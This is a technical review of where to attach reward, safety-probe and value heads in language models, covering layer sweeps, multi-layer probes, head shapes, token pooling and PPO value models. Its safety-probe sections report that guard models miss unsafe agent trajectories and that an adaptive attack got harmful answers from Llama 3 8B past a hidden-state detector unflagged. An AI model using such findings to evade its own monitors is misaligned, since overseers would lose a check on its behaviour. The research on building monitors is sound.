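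The unembedding matrix gives one reason to expect this. GPT-2 Large, for example, computes 50,257 logits from a final hidden state of 1,280 numbers, so almost any change in that state changes the probability of some token. The final state can therefore encode a judgement with large magnitude only if doing so doesn't make the predictions worse. Hidden states in the middle layers are less constrained because later layers can still change them.

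But there are reasons to expect the opposite. Attention keeps bringing information from earlier tokens to the last one, so in later layers the last token's state may reflect more of the text. The judgement may also help predict the next token, for example when a chatbot is about to refuse a request.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) provided general evidence for the hypothesis. They compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, and found that intermediate layers outperformed the last one by up to 16%. These tasks mostly depend on what a text is about, whereas a reward model compares answers to the same prompt, and those answers are usually about the same subject.

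### Safety probes that favour the middle

In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested the hypothesis on AI agents. They collected 9,487 trajectories (records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results) from six benchmarks and trained linear probes to detect the unsafe ones. They scored the probes by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. F1 combines precision, the share of items assigned to a class that belong to it, with recall, the share of items belonging to a class that are assigned to it.

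On Qwen3-4B, the validation score rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36, and fell to 79.0 at the last layer. Layer 22 was better by only 1.9 points, but stopping there also saves about 39% of the backbone's computation.

The team also built 180 pairs of trajectories with identical messages and actions. In the unsafe version, the description of the tool that the agent calls omits information. In one pair, the parameters "username" and "password" are shortened to "u" and "p", and the agent passes on the user's password anyway. Three guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to write a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", ranked these pairs no better than chance. Projecting the hidden states onto the average difference between safe and unsafe versions ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly inside the guards, and 98% inside ordinary language models.

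In a control, the team damaged the description of a tool that the agent never called. The projection in Qwen3-4B ranked the damaged version as less safe only 54% of the time, so the direction doesn't simply detect missing text.

The guards' failure is weaker evidence against the last layer than it seems, because a guard's verdict depends on a single fixed direction in the final hidden state, the "unsafe" row of the unembedding matrix minus the "safe" row. If the verdict is no better than chance, that direction doesn't separate safe from unsafe text, but a newly trained head on the same state still might. Jiao and Anderson's finding that the signal itself declines towards the last layer is more relevant to where to place a head.

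*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project with two of the same authors, found a similar pattern for ordinary chat. It trained probes on harmful prompts and responses from seven benchmarks. In Qwen3-4B, the middle layers outperformed the last layer and had the highest average F1, about 79. The two projects also share a method and a backbone, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

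*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) provides some further support. It compared two layers in each of four language models, and the shallower layer gave the better validation score in all four, whichever type of head was used. But neither layer was the model's last, so this shows only that a deeper layer isn't always better.

### Sweeps that favour other layers

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) found that late layers worked best in two chat models. They trained a separate classifier for each of the 14 kinds of harm in the BeaverTails dataset. Each classifier had two linear boundaries and labelled a text unsafe if it crossed either one. In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, average accuracy rose from 81.2% at layer 4 to 89.0% at the last layer. Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct did best at layer 30 of 32, but the version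 without chat training showed no trend across layers.

The team put the spread across layers at about 3 percentage points, compared with about 8 across models. Their results show a spread across layers of 2.8 points in the model without chat training, but 7.8 and 7.5 in the two chat models. For the chat models, the choice of layer therefore mattered about as much as the choice of model.

Uehara and colleagues suggest that chat training moves safety information to later layers, but the evidence is thin. The trend in Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), and accuracy fluctuated between layers (95.2% at layer 8, 91.0% at layer 24 and 98.5% at layer 30). Qwen3-4B has also had chat training, but its middle layers did best in both projects described above.

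Training on the safety task itself has a clearer effect. When Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned the whole backbone on their trajectories and repeated the layer selection, the chosen layer moved from 22 to 33 in Qwen and from 16 to 32, the last layer, in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe then scored about the same as the fine-tuned model's own verdict, with 84.3 against 84.2 for Qwen and 85.4 against 85.8 for Llama. A middle layer's advantage in a frozen model can therefore disappear once the backbone is fine-tuned on the task.

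*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained only on safe texts. The detector converts hidden states into sparse autoencoder features, groups the safe texts into clusters, and gives a new text a high score if it is far from the nearest cluster's centre. The team tested the detector at different layers of three models and measured how well the score separated safe responses from responses to HarmBench, a collection of attacks on chatbots. For Gemma 4 26B, layer 12 gave the best AUC, 0.963, compared with 0.828 at layer 25, which the team used for its main results.

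| Study | Model | Task and measure | Best layer tested | Best score | Deepest layer tested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and Anderson | Qwen3-4B | Unsafe agent trajectories, macro-F1 | 22 of 36 | 80.9 | 79.0 | 1.9 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Harmful prompts and responses, F1 | Middle | About 79 | Lower (graph only) | – |
| Uehara and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | BeaverTails, accuracy | 28 of 28 | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0 |
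| Uehara and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct | BeaverTails, accuracy | 30 of 32 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 1.3 |
| Uehara and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | BeaverTails, accuracy | 4 and 20 of 32 | 95.6% | 94.2% | 1.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | HarmBench, AUC | 25 | 0.956 | 0.921 (layer 30) | 0.035 |
| Chen and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | HarmBench, AUC | 20 | 0.966 | 0.861 (layer 23) | 0.105 |
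| Chen and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | HarmBench, AUC | 12 | 0.963 | 0.930 (layer 29) | 0.033 |

The results for the unsupervised detector are weak evidence about where a trained head should go. In Llama 3 8B, the AUC rises from 0.799 at layer 24 to 0.956 at layer 25, then falls to 0.785 at layer 28. One layer adds a single update to the residual stream, so the information is unlikely to change that much. The team trained a new autoencoder at each layer, ran the detector once, and kept the number of clusters and features selected for the main layer. Some of the variation probably comes from this setup.

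At layer 25 of Gemma, the detector averaged an AUC of 0.856 over three kinds of unsafe text. A linear probe trained with labels on the same layer's raw hidden states averaged 0.961, so the layer contained information about safety that the detector did not use.

### Combining several layers

A head doesn't have to use just one layer. A linear head on all L layers computes

r = b + w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w_L·x_L

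where x_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Each x_ℓ is the starting vector plus the updates u₁ to u_ℓ that the layers have added so far. If we collect the terms for one update, u_j, its total contribution to the score is

(w_j + w_{j+1} + … + w_L)·u_j

A head that reads every layer can give each layer's update its own weight vector, while a head on the last layer has to apply the same weight vector to all of them (ignoring normalisation).

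A head that reads every layer's update can use information that later layers erase. Suppose that, for harmful texts only, layer 10 adds (1, 0) to the hidden state and layer 30 adds (−1, 0). The two updates cancel, so a head on the last layer can't distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. A head on all layers can give weight to the first update and ignore the second.

Jiao and colleagues combined layers in a method called SIREN. They trained a linear probe at each layer with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and kept the coordinates with the largest weights. They then multiplied each layer's coordinates by a number from 0 for the worst-performing layer to 1 for the best, and concatenated the results as input to an MLP. On Qwen3-4B, SIREN's average F1 was 86.7, about 8 points above the best single-layer probe and 3.3 points above a guard model fine-tuned from the same backbone.

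The performance-based layer weights account for only a small part of this. In the two smallest models, they raised the average by 1.3 points over equal weights, and nearly half of that gain came from one of the seven benchmarks. The method also worked with few coordinates. In Llama 3.2 1B, using 571 of the 32,706 coordinates gave an F1 of 84.0, compared with 85.7 using all of them.

SIREN adds layers and also replaces a linear probe with an MLP, so the 8-point gain can't be attributed to the layers alone. Jiao and Anderson provide a cleaner comparison that uses only linear probes. On their test trajectories, a single probe scored 80.7 for Qwen and 81.6 for Llama. Averaging the outputs of several probes raised these scores to 85.4 and 85.1. The probes could also differ in how they pooled the tokens and in regularisation strength, so the extra layers may not account for all of the gain.

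Joining selected coordinates from many layers, as in SIREN, gave 86.2 for Qwen and 85.4 for Llama. Leaving out the layers above 22 in Qwen lowered its score to 85.3, so the top 14 layers added only about 1 point, whereas going from one probe to several added almost 5.

### Preferences and answer quality

The same method works for preference pairs, with a Bradley-Terry head trained at each layer on the difference between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses. Anything the two responses share, such as the prompt's topic, largely cancels out, so a layer that is good for classifying topics may be poor for predicting preferences.

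Two methods from 2025 suggest that lower layers contain useful information about answer quality. In *Beyond the Surface*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues prompted a frozen language model to grade responses with a number. They applied the unembedding matrix at many layers, not just the last, and combined the logits for each possible grade. The combined grades agreed with human grades up to 7.5% better than the best baseline did.

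In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Wu and colleagues built a small reward model called SWIFT. For each token of a response, a linear layer takes the generating model's hidden states from all layers and outputs a reward r_t and a weight g_t between 0 and 1. The response's score is the weighted average

r = (g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g_T r_T) / (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

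If three tokens have rewards of 2, −1 and 0 and weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.13. In best-of-N selection on MATH, a set of competition problems, SWIFT was 12.7% more accurate than a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with less than 0.005% of the parameters. SWIFT adds almost no computation because the language model has already produced the hidden states while writing the response.

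SWIFT's results are good evidence that a useful reward head can be built on a frozen model's hidden states. They are weaker evidence about which layer is best, because SWIFT also uses every token and trains on the generating model's own responses. Either difference could explain its advantage over a general reward model.

By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that a policy's hidden states reflect preference labels more strongly in deeper layers. They measured the similarity of hidden states, not probe accuracy, but their result gives no reason to expect that preferences are easiest to extract from the middle layers.

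A head like SWIFT's is also risky as a reward for reinforcement learning because, as with the probes on a policy described earlier, training would change the hidden states it reads.

### Choosing a layer fairly

If researchers pick the best of many layers and report its score on the same data, that score will be too high on average. Suppose all 36 layers are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the best score will be about 2.1 points too high on average. Errors at different layers are usually similar, because researchers test every probe on the same texts. With a correlation of 0.9, the excess falls to about 0.7 points. The last layer's score isn't inflated in this way, so even the smaller excess can make an intermediate layer look better than the last layer when it isn't.

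To avoid inflating their score through layer selection, Jiao and Anderson chose the layer on validation data and scored the test set once. The score was 80.9 on validation data and 80.7 on the test set, so selection did little to inflate it. But the 1.9-point gap between layer 22 and the last layer is between validation scores, and they report no test score for a last-layer probe. For Uehara and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, the best scores in the table come from the same results that identify the best layer, so gaps of 1 or 2 points there may not be real.

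A linear sweep could underrate a layer that holds the information in a form an MLP can extract and a linear probe can't. Oldfield and colleagues compared linear probes with MLPs and with polynomials, which also use products of several coordinates. They used WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised attacks. At the chosen layers, the more flexible heads raised the test F1 by at most 1.5 points, from 83.2 to 84.8 in Llama 3.2 3B. This suggests that SIREN's 8-point gain doesn't come mainly from its MLP, although the data and models were different.

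The effect of token position is harder to separate from that of layer. Jiao et al. and Oldfield et al. averaged the hidden states of all tokens, whereas Chen et al. used the hidden state of the response's last token. Jiao and Anderson tried the last token, the average, and the two joined together, and selected the joined version for each backbone based on validation results.

Averaging can favour lower layers. If a middle layer has detected a harmful phrase but attention hasn't yet carried that information to the last token, only the average contains it. A middle layer that performs best with averaging may therefore be a poor choice for a standard reward head, which uses only the last token's state. Averaging also dilutes local evidence, since a harmful sentence of 20 tokens makes up only 4% of the average over a 500-token response.

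### New data and deliberate attacks

Layer sweeps usually test probes on texts similar to their training data. To test probes on unfamiliar data, Jiao and Anderson held out each of six benchmarks in turn, trained on the other five, and scored every trajectory in the held-out one. They also evaluated AgentDoG, a guard model designed for agents, as released.

| Detector | Backbone | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
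|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer probe | Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Many layers | Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Single-layer probe | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Many layers | Llama 3.1 8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |
| AgentDoG | Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |

The probes' large lead over the guard model nearly disappeared, and the single-layer Llama probe scored below it. Much of what the probes had learned was evidently specific to the benchmarks, perhaps including how each one defines "unsafe". Using many layers still helped, by 3.1 points for Qwen and 5.2 for Llama. The team tested individual layers only on familiar benchmarks, so layer 22's small advantage over the last layer may not hold on new ones.

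Oldfield and colleagues found a similar drop within one dataset. Their linear probes had F1 scores of 95 to 98 on validation data drawn at random from WildGuardMix's training set, but only 83 to 88 on its official test set. For Qwen3-30B, replacing the linear probe with an MLP raised the validation score from 95.8 to 97.6, but the test score stayed at 85.5. A difference of a point or two between layers on validation data could also fail to appear on the test set.

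Sensitivity to new data can also cause false alarms. Chen and colleagues set their detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of familiar safe texts, then gave it harmless texts from two new sources. The detector flagged 15.5% of these with Llama 3 8B and 83.2% with Qwen3-8B.

The detector also failed against attacks tailored to the language model. An adaptive attack on Llama 3 8B obtained harmful answers to 49 of 50 requests, and the detector flagged none of them when reading the layer where it had an AUC of 0.956 on HarmBench. The attacker had optimised only against the model's tendency to refuse, without trying to lower the detector's score.

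## Head shape, token position and layer when the whole model is trained

Developers train most reward models end to end, so a layer that works badly in the frozen model may improve during training. In the earlier example of erased information, layer 10 added (1, 0) to the hidden state of harmful texts and layer 30 added (−1, 0), so a head on the last layer couldn't detect them. Suppose layer 30 adds (−c, 0), where c starts at 1, and training can change both c and the head's first weight, v. The score of harmful texts minus the score of harmless texts is then v(1 − c), which starts at zero. A reward model should score harmful texts lower, so training has to make this difference negative. Gradient descent therefore lowers c if v starts below zero and raises c if v starts above zero. In both cases, the two layers' updates stop canceling and the head begins to receive the signal. This fails only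 if v starts at exactly zero, because then neither v nor c has a gradient.

### Depth and representation

A head at layer k gets no input from the layers above it and sends them no gradient, so engineers can delete those layers without affecting it. In a 32-layer model, a head at layer 16 uses only half the layers, so it takes about half as much compute to train and run as a head at layer 32. If it scores lower, the middle layer may represent quality less well, or the 16-layer network may be too small.

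Ignoring normalisation, one can write the full-depth score as

r = b + w·x_k + w·(u_{k+1} + … + u_L)

where x_k is the residual stream after layer k and each u is a later layer's update. If training makes the later updates contribute nothing along w, the full model computes exactly what the shortened one would. In principle, then, a last-layer head can fit the training data at least as well as any earlier one, whichever layer was best before training. It could still do worse on new data, since more trainable layers give the model more ways to exploit spurious features.

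*How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) placed a classifier at each layer of BERT, a 12-layer language model, fine-tuned the model, and measured its errors on IMDb film reviews. The error rate was 11.07% at the first layer, 6.83% at the sixth, 6.04% at the ninth and 5.42% at the last. Combining layers did not lower it further. Combining the last four gave between 5.42% and 5.44%, depending on the method, and concatenating all twelve gave 5.44%. The 0.02-point difference amounts to five of the 25,000 reviews in the test set.

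*FinBERT* (2019) found the same order for sentiment in financial texts. Accuracy rose from 76% with the head on the first layer to 86% with it on the last, and the average of all layers gave 84%. One of the paper's two explanations for the rise is that putting the head on a higher layer means training a larger model. Neither experiment separates the effect of model size from that of the representation's quality.

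### One linear layer or several

The head's shape is easier to vary than its depth in the model, and two recent projects on reward models for answers about images or video have varied it. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used about 200,000 preference pairs and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL backbone to test different numbers of layers in the head and different activation functions between them, such as SiLU, which multiplies each number by its sigmoid.

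| Layers in the head | Activation | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | None | 71.2% | 87.1% |
| 2 | None | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| 2 | Tanh | 74.8% | 90.1% |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5% | 92.9% |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4% | 90.6% |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1% | 88.2% |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5% | 88.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the one-layer linear head performs worst and the two-layer head with SiLU performs best. However, the linear head was worst only on the second benchmark, since the four-layer head did worse on the first.

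The second row is a useful control. Two linear layers with nothing between them compute

w₂·(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (W₁ᵀw₂)·h + constant

which is just another linear head. It can't represent anything that the one-layer head can't, yet it scored 2.9 points higher on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. That difference must come from how training went, or from chance. The gains for the SiLU head, 5.3 and 5.8 points over the linear one, are larger. But a third layer removes almost all of the gain on VL-RewardBench, and a fifth restores some of it. It's hard to see why a head's quality would really go up and down like this, so single training runs probably vary by several points.

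*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller difference. The team trained Molmo2-4B with LoRA on 73,000 preference samples and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. A two-layer SiLU head scored 64.8, a linear head 64.0, and two-layer heads with four other activations between 60.5 and 64.0. The team says this agrees with BaseReward, and SiLU did come first in both. But SiLU had almost no advantage on the two benchmarks the projects share, scoring 62.1 against 62.0 on VL-RewardBench and 88.8 against 88.2 on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The latter has only 170 pairs, so the difference there is a single pair. Tanh, the runner-up among BaseReward's activations on both benchmarks, had the lowest average in *You Only Judge Once*.

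The SiLU head has about 2.6 million weights, compared with the linear head's 2,561, but the effect may be small because the backbone's last MLP block is already a nonlinear function of the same kind and much larger. If training can adapt that block, an extra hidden layer in the head adds little. The GRM comparison described earlier is consistent with this, since a linear head did slightly better than a two-layer one. The evidence for replacing the linear head in a fully trained reward model is therefore weak, though the replacement adds almost no compute.

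### Last token, mean or a window

The same Molmo2 experiments compared ways of turning a response's many hidden states into one vector.

| Vector given to the head | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last token | 64.8 |
| Mean of all the response's tokens | 64.6 |
| First and last tokens, joined | 63.4 |
| First plus last | 63.3 |
| First minus last | 62.7 |

The joined version contains the whole last-token vector, and its head could learn to give the rest no weight. Missing information therefore can't explain its 1.4-point deficit, so a gap of that size is weak evidence about which tokens matter. The last-token and mean versions are effectively tied.

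The results depended more on what the last token can attend to. Yang and colleagues put all the candidate responses into one sequence, so each response's hidden states also depend on the responses before it. Scoring responses separately with the same backbone lowered the average from 64.8 to 54.0. With a Qwen3-VL backbone, it fell only from 65.1 to 63.0.

The tie between last token and mean holds when a model is trained and used with the same method. It doesn't imply that one can switch methods after training. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that a standard reward model's outputs are largely incoherent at intermediate tokens and become meaningful only near the end of the text, as one would expect when the loss applies only to the last position.

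*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects in a model whose backbone stays frozen. Its reward model judges questions a reviewer might ask about a scientific paper, with yes-or-no labels for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. It pools the hidden states of the last 50 output tokens of gpt-oss-20b into one vector of 2,880 numbers. A separate transformer head for each label splits this vector into segments and attends across them. The head doesn't attend to individual tokens, because pooling has merged them. As an ablation, the team also trained the backbone. The table gives mean accuracy over the three labels.

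| Head | Pooling | Frozen backbone | Trained backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | None | 62% | 63% |
| MLP | Last 50 tokens | 65% | 67% |
| MLP | Last 128 tokens | – | 66% |
| Transformer | None | 69% | 70% |
| Transformer | Last 50 tokens | 72% | 73% |
| Transformer | Last 128 tokens | 71% | 72% |

The transformer head added 6 or 7 points, pooling 50 tokens added 3 or 4, and training the backbone added only 1 or 2. The gap between the two heads hardly narrowed in the last column, though it should have if training the backbone could substitute for a more flexible head. But the dataset has only 572 annotated questions, very little for adapting a 20-billion-parameter model. If the team had held out a fifth of them for testing, one percentage point would be three or four labels. These results are much more relevant to someone with a few hundred labels and a frozen model than to someone with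 100,000 preference pairs.

However, training the language model itself can be worthwhile even with a few hundred labels. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested language models that judge which of two answers is better, and gave several methods the same 256 human labels. On average, the judges' own verdicts were right 55.0% of the time, a probe on the frozen judge 63.4%, and a judge trained with LoRA 72.4%. In a separate test with 3,349 labels and a 24-billion-parameter judge, the probe reached 75.3% and full fine-tuning 65.9%. That fine-tuning used default settings and trained the judge to write out its verdict, so the result is weak evidence about a reward head trained with its backbone.

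### Models cut off at an earlier layer

SARM, which puts its head on sparse features, comes closest to a direct test of shortened reward models. It did almost as well with half its layers as with all of them. But every version had a frozen sparse encoder between the backbone and the head, so an ordinary linear head might behave differently.

More evidence comes from re-rankers, which score how relevant a document is to a search query. Many are built like reward models, and their developers care about speed because each search requires many scores.

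- *Matryoshka Re-Ranker* (2025) trains a scoring head at every layer, so that users can remove as many top layers as they like.
- *miniReranker* (2026), which handles images as well as text, reaches about 95% of its final-layer performance with less than 60% of the network's depth.
- *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) computes relevance from attention weights, without a trained head. Removing up to half of the layers, from the top, kept accuracy almost the same and cut latency by 40%.
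- *How Relevance Emerges* (2025) trained re-rankers with LoRA and then reset the updates in chosen layers to see which ones mattered. Layers 5 to 15 contributed most.

The last result suggests that much of the effect of training occurs well below the head, and that later layers pass the result upwards. The middle layers have a larger advantage in untrained re-rankers. In *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026), ranking quality rose towards the middle layers and fell towards the last, and the best single layer always beat an average over all layers.

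This may not carry over to reward models. Relevance, like the text-embedding tasks in the previous section, depends largely on topic, and answers to the same prompt usually share a topic. A 5% relative loss is also not small for a reward model, since it would lower an accuracy of 80% to 76%.

Mukherjee and Sitaram give a further reason for caution: the depth at which a judge formed its decision depended on the task. They ran judges on the same two answers in both orders and copied the hidden state at one layer from one run into the other. In the median judge, this began to flip the verdict 58% of the way through the network, although the unembedding matrix couldn't decode the verdict until 91%. This suggests that the top third of the network may be dispensable for comparisons. When the judge graded a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed at 90% to 100% of the depth. An ordinary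 reward model also scores one answer at a time, but it doesn't have to produce a grade as a word, so a head trained at a lower layer might still work.

They also report that, in finished reward models, a middle layer can agree with human labels better than the model's own head does, with a rank correlation of 0.355 for the best layer and 0.055 for the head. This is the most direct evidence that a trained last layer can be the wrong place to read the score. However, the heads had almost completely failed on these texts, so the result may not apply where reward models work normally. The comparison also changes both the layer and the method of reading the score. A new head fitted to the last layer might have done just as well, which would mean the problem was in w rather than h.

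### Judges that combine grades across layers

Lai and colleagues' method for combining a frozen judge's grades across layers, mentioned in the previous section, is called LAGER. If z_ℓ(s) is the logit for grade s at layer ℓ, LAGER computes

z(s) = a₀z₀(s) + a₁z₁(s) + … + a_L z_L(s)

grade = sum over s of s × P(s), where P = softmax(z).

For example, if grades 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the result is 4.1. The only trained parameters are the layer weights a, fitted once for each model on a small set of human grades.

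The table shows the average rank correlation with human grades on three benchmarks. The middle and final columns both use the expected grade, but the middle column takes it from the last layer alone, so the difference between them shows the effect of adding the other layers.

| Judge | Last layer, most likely grade | Last layer, expected grade | All layers, expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.352 |
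| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3 8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.531 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.570 |

Adding the other layers improved every judge's results, by 0.010 to 0.075. But with equal weights instead of fitted ones, InternLM3's average fell to 0.436, below its last-layer result. And when the team used the most likely grade instead of the expected one, adding layers lowered InternLM3's correlation on one benchmark from 0.423 to 0.373.

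Mukherjee and Sitaram found no such benefit on two sets of graded answers in Indian languages. A layer chosen on separate data beat the last layer for 52% of judges on one set and 50% on the other, about what chance would produce. But the judges' ordinary grades had almost no correlation with the human grades on these sets (−0.006 and 0.013), so there may have been nothing for any layer to add.

LAGER reads quality using the unembedding matrix's rows for the grade tokens, which pretraining fitted to the last layer, instead of training a new direction. Its gains show that a frozen judge's output leaves out useful information. A reward head trained with its backbone may already recover that information.

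### An experiment that would settle it

There seems to be no published experiment that trains ordinary reward models with heads at several depths and holds everything else equal. ANCHOR's middle-layer variant doesn't fill the gap, because it changes which layers training constrains and leaves the head at the top. With a 32-layer backbone, the experiment would need three kinds of model, all trained on the same preference pairs:

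1. Models with the head at layer 8, 16, 24 or 32 and no layers above it. The learning rate needs tuning separately at each depth, since the best rate for 32 layers may not suit 8.
2. A complete smaller model that costs as much per text as the 16-layer version. If the shortened model wins, the advantage can't come from extra compute.
3. A 32-layer model whose head reads layers 16 and 32 together. It has the same depth as the ordinary model and only a few thousand more weights, so a clear gain would mean that the last layer loses useful information even after training.

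Accuracy on familiar pairs would be the least informative result, since the full-depth model can match the shallower models there. Pairs on new subjects and pairs in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted are more useful tests. If the 24-layer model matched the full one on familiar pairs and beat it on these, the top layers would probably have learned features specific to the training data. If the two matched on all the pairs, developers could still save a quarter of the computation by using the 24-layer model.

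The last step is to train policies against each model and track a gold score well past the 5 nats where the GRM experiments stopped best-of-N selection. Comparing models with equal accuracy on familiar pairs would show whether depth affects overoptimisation independently of that accuracy. GRM needed 30 GPU-hours for 2 billion parameters and 40,000 pairs. At that rate, training 30 reward models (six designs with five random seeds each) would take about 900 GPU-hours, not counting tuning or policy training.

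## Value heads in reinforcement learning

Unlike a reward head, a value head has to predict, at every token of an unfinished text, the reward that the current policy will eventually obtain. The correct value depends on the policy as well as the text. Half a proof might have a value of 0.9 for a strong policy and 0.2 for a weak one. The correct values therefore change as the policy improves, and the head has to keep learning.

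The simplest version trains each prediction to minimize its squared error against R, the reward for the finished response. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and the policy succeeds in 40% of continuations from some point, the best prediction there is 0.4.

### How PPO uses the value

PPO changes each token's probability in proportion to its advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected. The simplest estimate is

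A_t = R − V_t

where V_t is the value just before the policy writes the token. If V_t is 0.4 and the final reward is 1, the advantage is 0.6 and the token becomes more likely. If the reward is 0, the advantage is −0.4. With a 40% success rate, these average to zero.

Suppose the reward is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and the value head wrongly predicts 1. The advantages are then 0 and −1, but the expected update stays the same. V_t depends only on the text before the token, so subtracting it shifts the advantage by the same amount for every possible next token, and the effect on the update averages to zero. The wrong prediction does make the updates noisier. The average squared advantage is 0.24 with the correct value of 0.4, 0.40 with no value, and 0.60 with the wrong one, so a bad value head can be worse than none.

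Researchers track how well a value model predicts rewards with explained variance, 1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant prediction. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks in a computer terminal, reports runs with an explained variance of −39, meaning that the variance of the errors was 40 times that of the rewards. Raising the value model's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's increased explained variance to 0.11.

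PPO usually also uses the predictions at later tokens, through generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …, with δ_t = V_{t+1} − V_t

At the last token, R replaces V_{t+1}. If three tokens have values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 and the reward is 1, the δs are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4. With λ = 1, each advantage is the sum of the δs from that token onward, which equals R − V_t, so the advantages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. With λ = 0, the advantages are the δs themselves, and PPO makes the second token less likely because the predicted value fell after it.

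A lower λ reduces the noise from later tokens, but it can bias the update because V_{t+1} depends on the token being evaluated. If the 0.7 should have been 0.4, the first token gets 0.3 too much credit with λ = 0.

### Starting from a reward model

The InstructGPT team started the value model as a copy of the reward model. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this fails badly when responses contain long reasoning. When they trained Qwen2.5 32B this way to solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a rule-based checker supplying the reward, the responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell.

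The reward model had learned to score only the final token. It gave lower scores at earlier tokens, apparently because the text was still incomplete. Its scores therefore rose over the course of the response, which made the temporal-difference errors (δ) positive on average and gave the earliest tokens the largest advantages. The team argues that this led the policy to favour early tokens and write shorter responses.

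That explanation is incomplete, because an error that is the same for every possible next token cancels out. A bias requires V_{t+1} to differ between tokens, which it probably does here. A token that makes the answer look closer to finished should get a higher V_{t+1}, and PPO with the usual λ of 0.95 would reinforce that token.

The value model's training targets also used λ = 0.95. A reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, so the targets for early tokens come almost entirely from the model's own later predictions.

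The team's method, VC-PPO, makes two changes:

1. Before training the policy, it freezes the policy, samples responses and trains the value model on their actual rewards.
2. During training, it uses λ = 1 for the value model's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages.

With a context of 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 41.9% accuracy on AIME, compared with 5.6% for ordinary PPO and 35.8% for GRPO. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. Yuan and colleagues emphasise an improvement from 5.6% to 49.0%, but this compares PPO at the shorter context length with VC-PPO at the longer one.

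VC-PPO scored 29.4% without the second change. A run with λ = 1 for both the policy and the value model got the same score, so this comparison probably shows that the policy needs a λ below 1, not that the value model needs λ = 1. The team also argues that any value function leaves the policy's expected update unbiased, but their derivation removes only V_t, and the later values remain whenever λ is below 1.

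*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method by setting the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05 × response length in tokens), which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. It also made several changes unrelated to the value model, including adding a loss that trains the policy to imitate correct responses. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 with the same 32-billion-parameter model.

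| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| DAPO (an improved GRPO, no value model) | 50% |
| VAPO | 60% |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11% |
| VAPO without separate λs | 33% |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45% |
| VAPO without the imitation loss | 54% |

Value pretraining matters most by far. The 10-point lead over DAPO overstates the value model's contribution, because part of the lead comes from an imitation loss that DAPO doesn't use. Without that loss, the lead is 4 points.

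### Why many methods dropped the value model

GRPO needs no value model because it samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, the number it subtracts from each reward. If three of eight responses are correct, the baseline is 0.375, so a correct response gets 0.625 and a wrong one −0.375, before GRPO rescales them. Unlike a value model, this baseline isn't trained, so it can't start out badly trained or lag behind the policy. GRPO also saves memory, since the value model in PPO is typically another full-sized language model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that this doubles the memory requirement.

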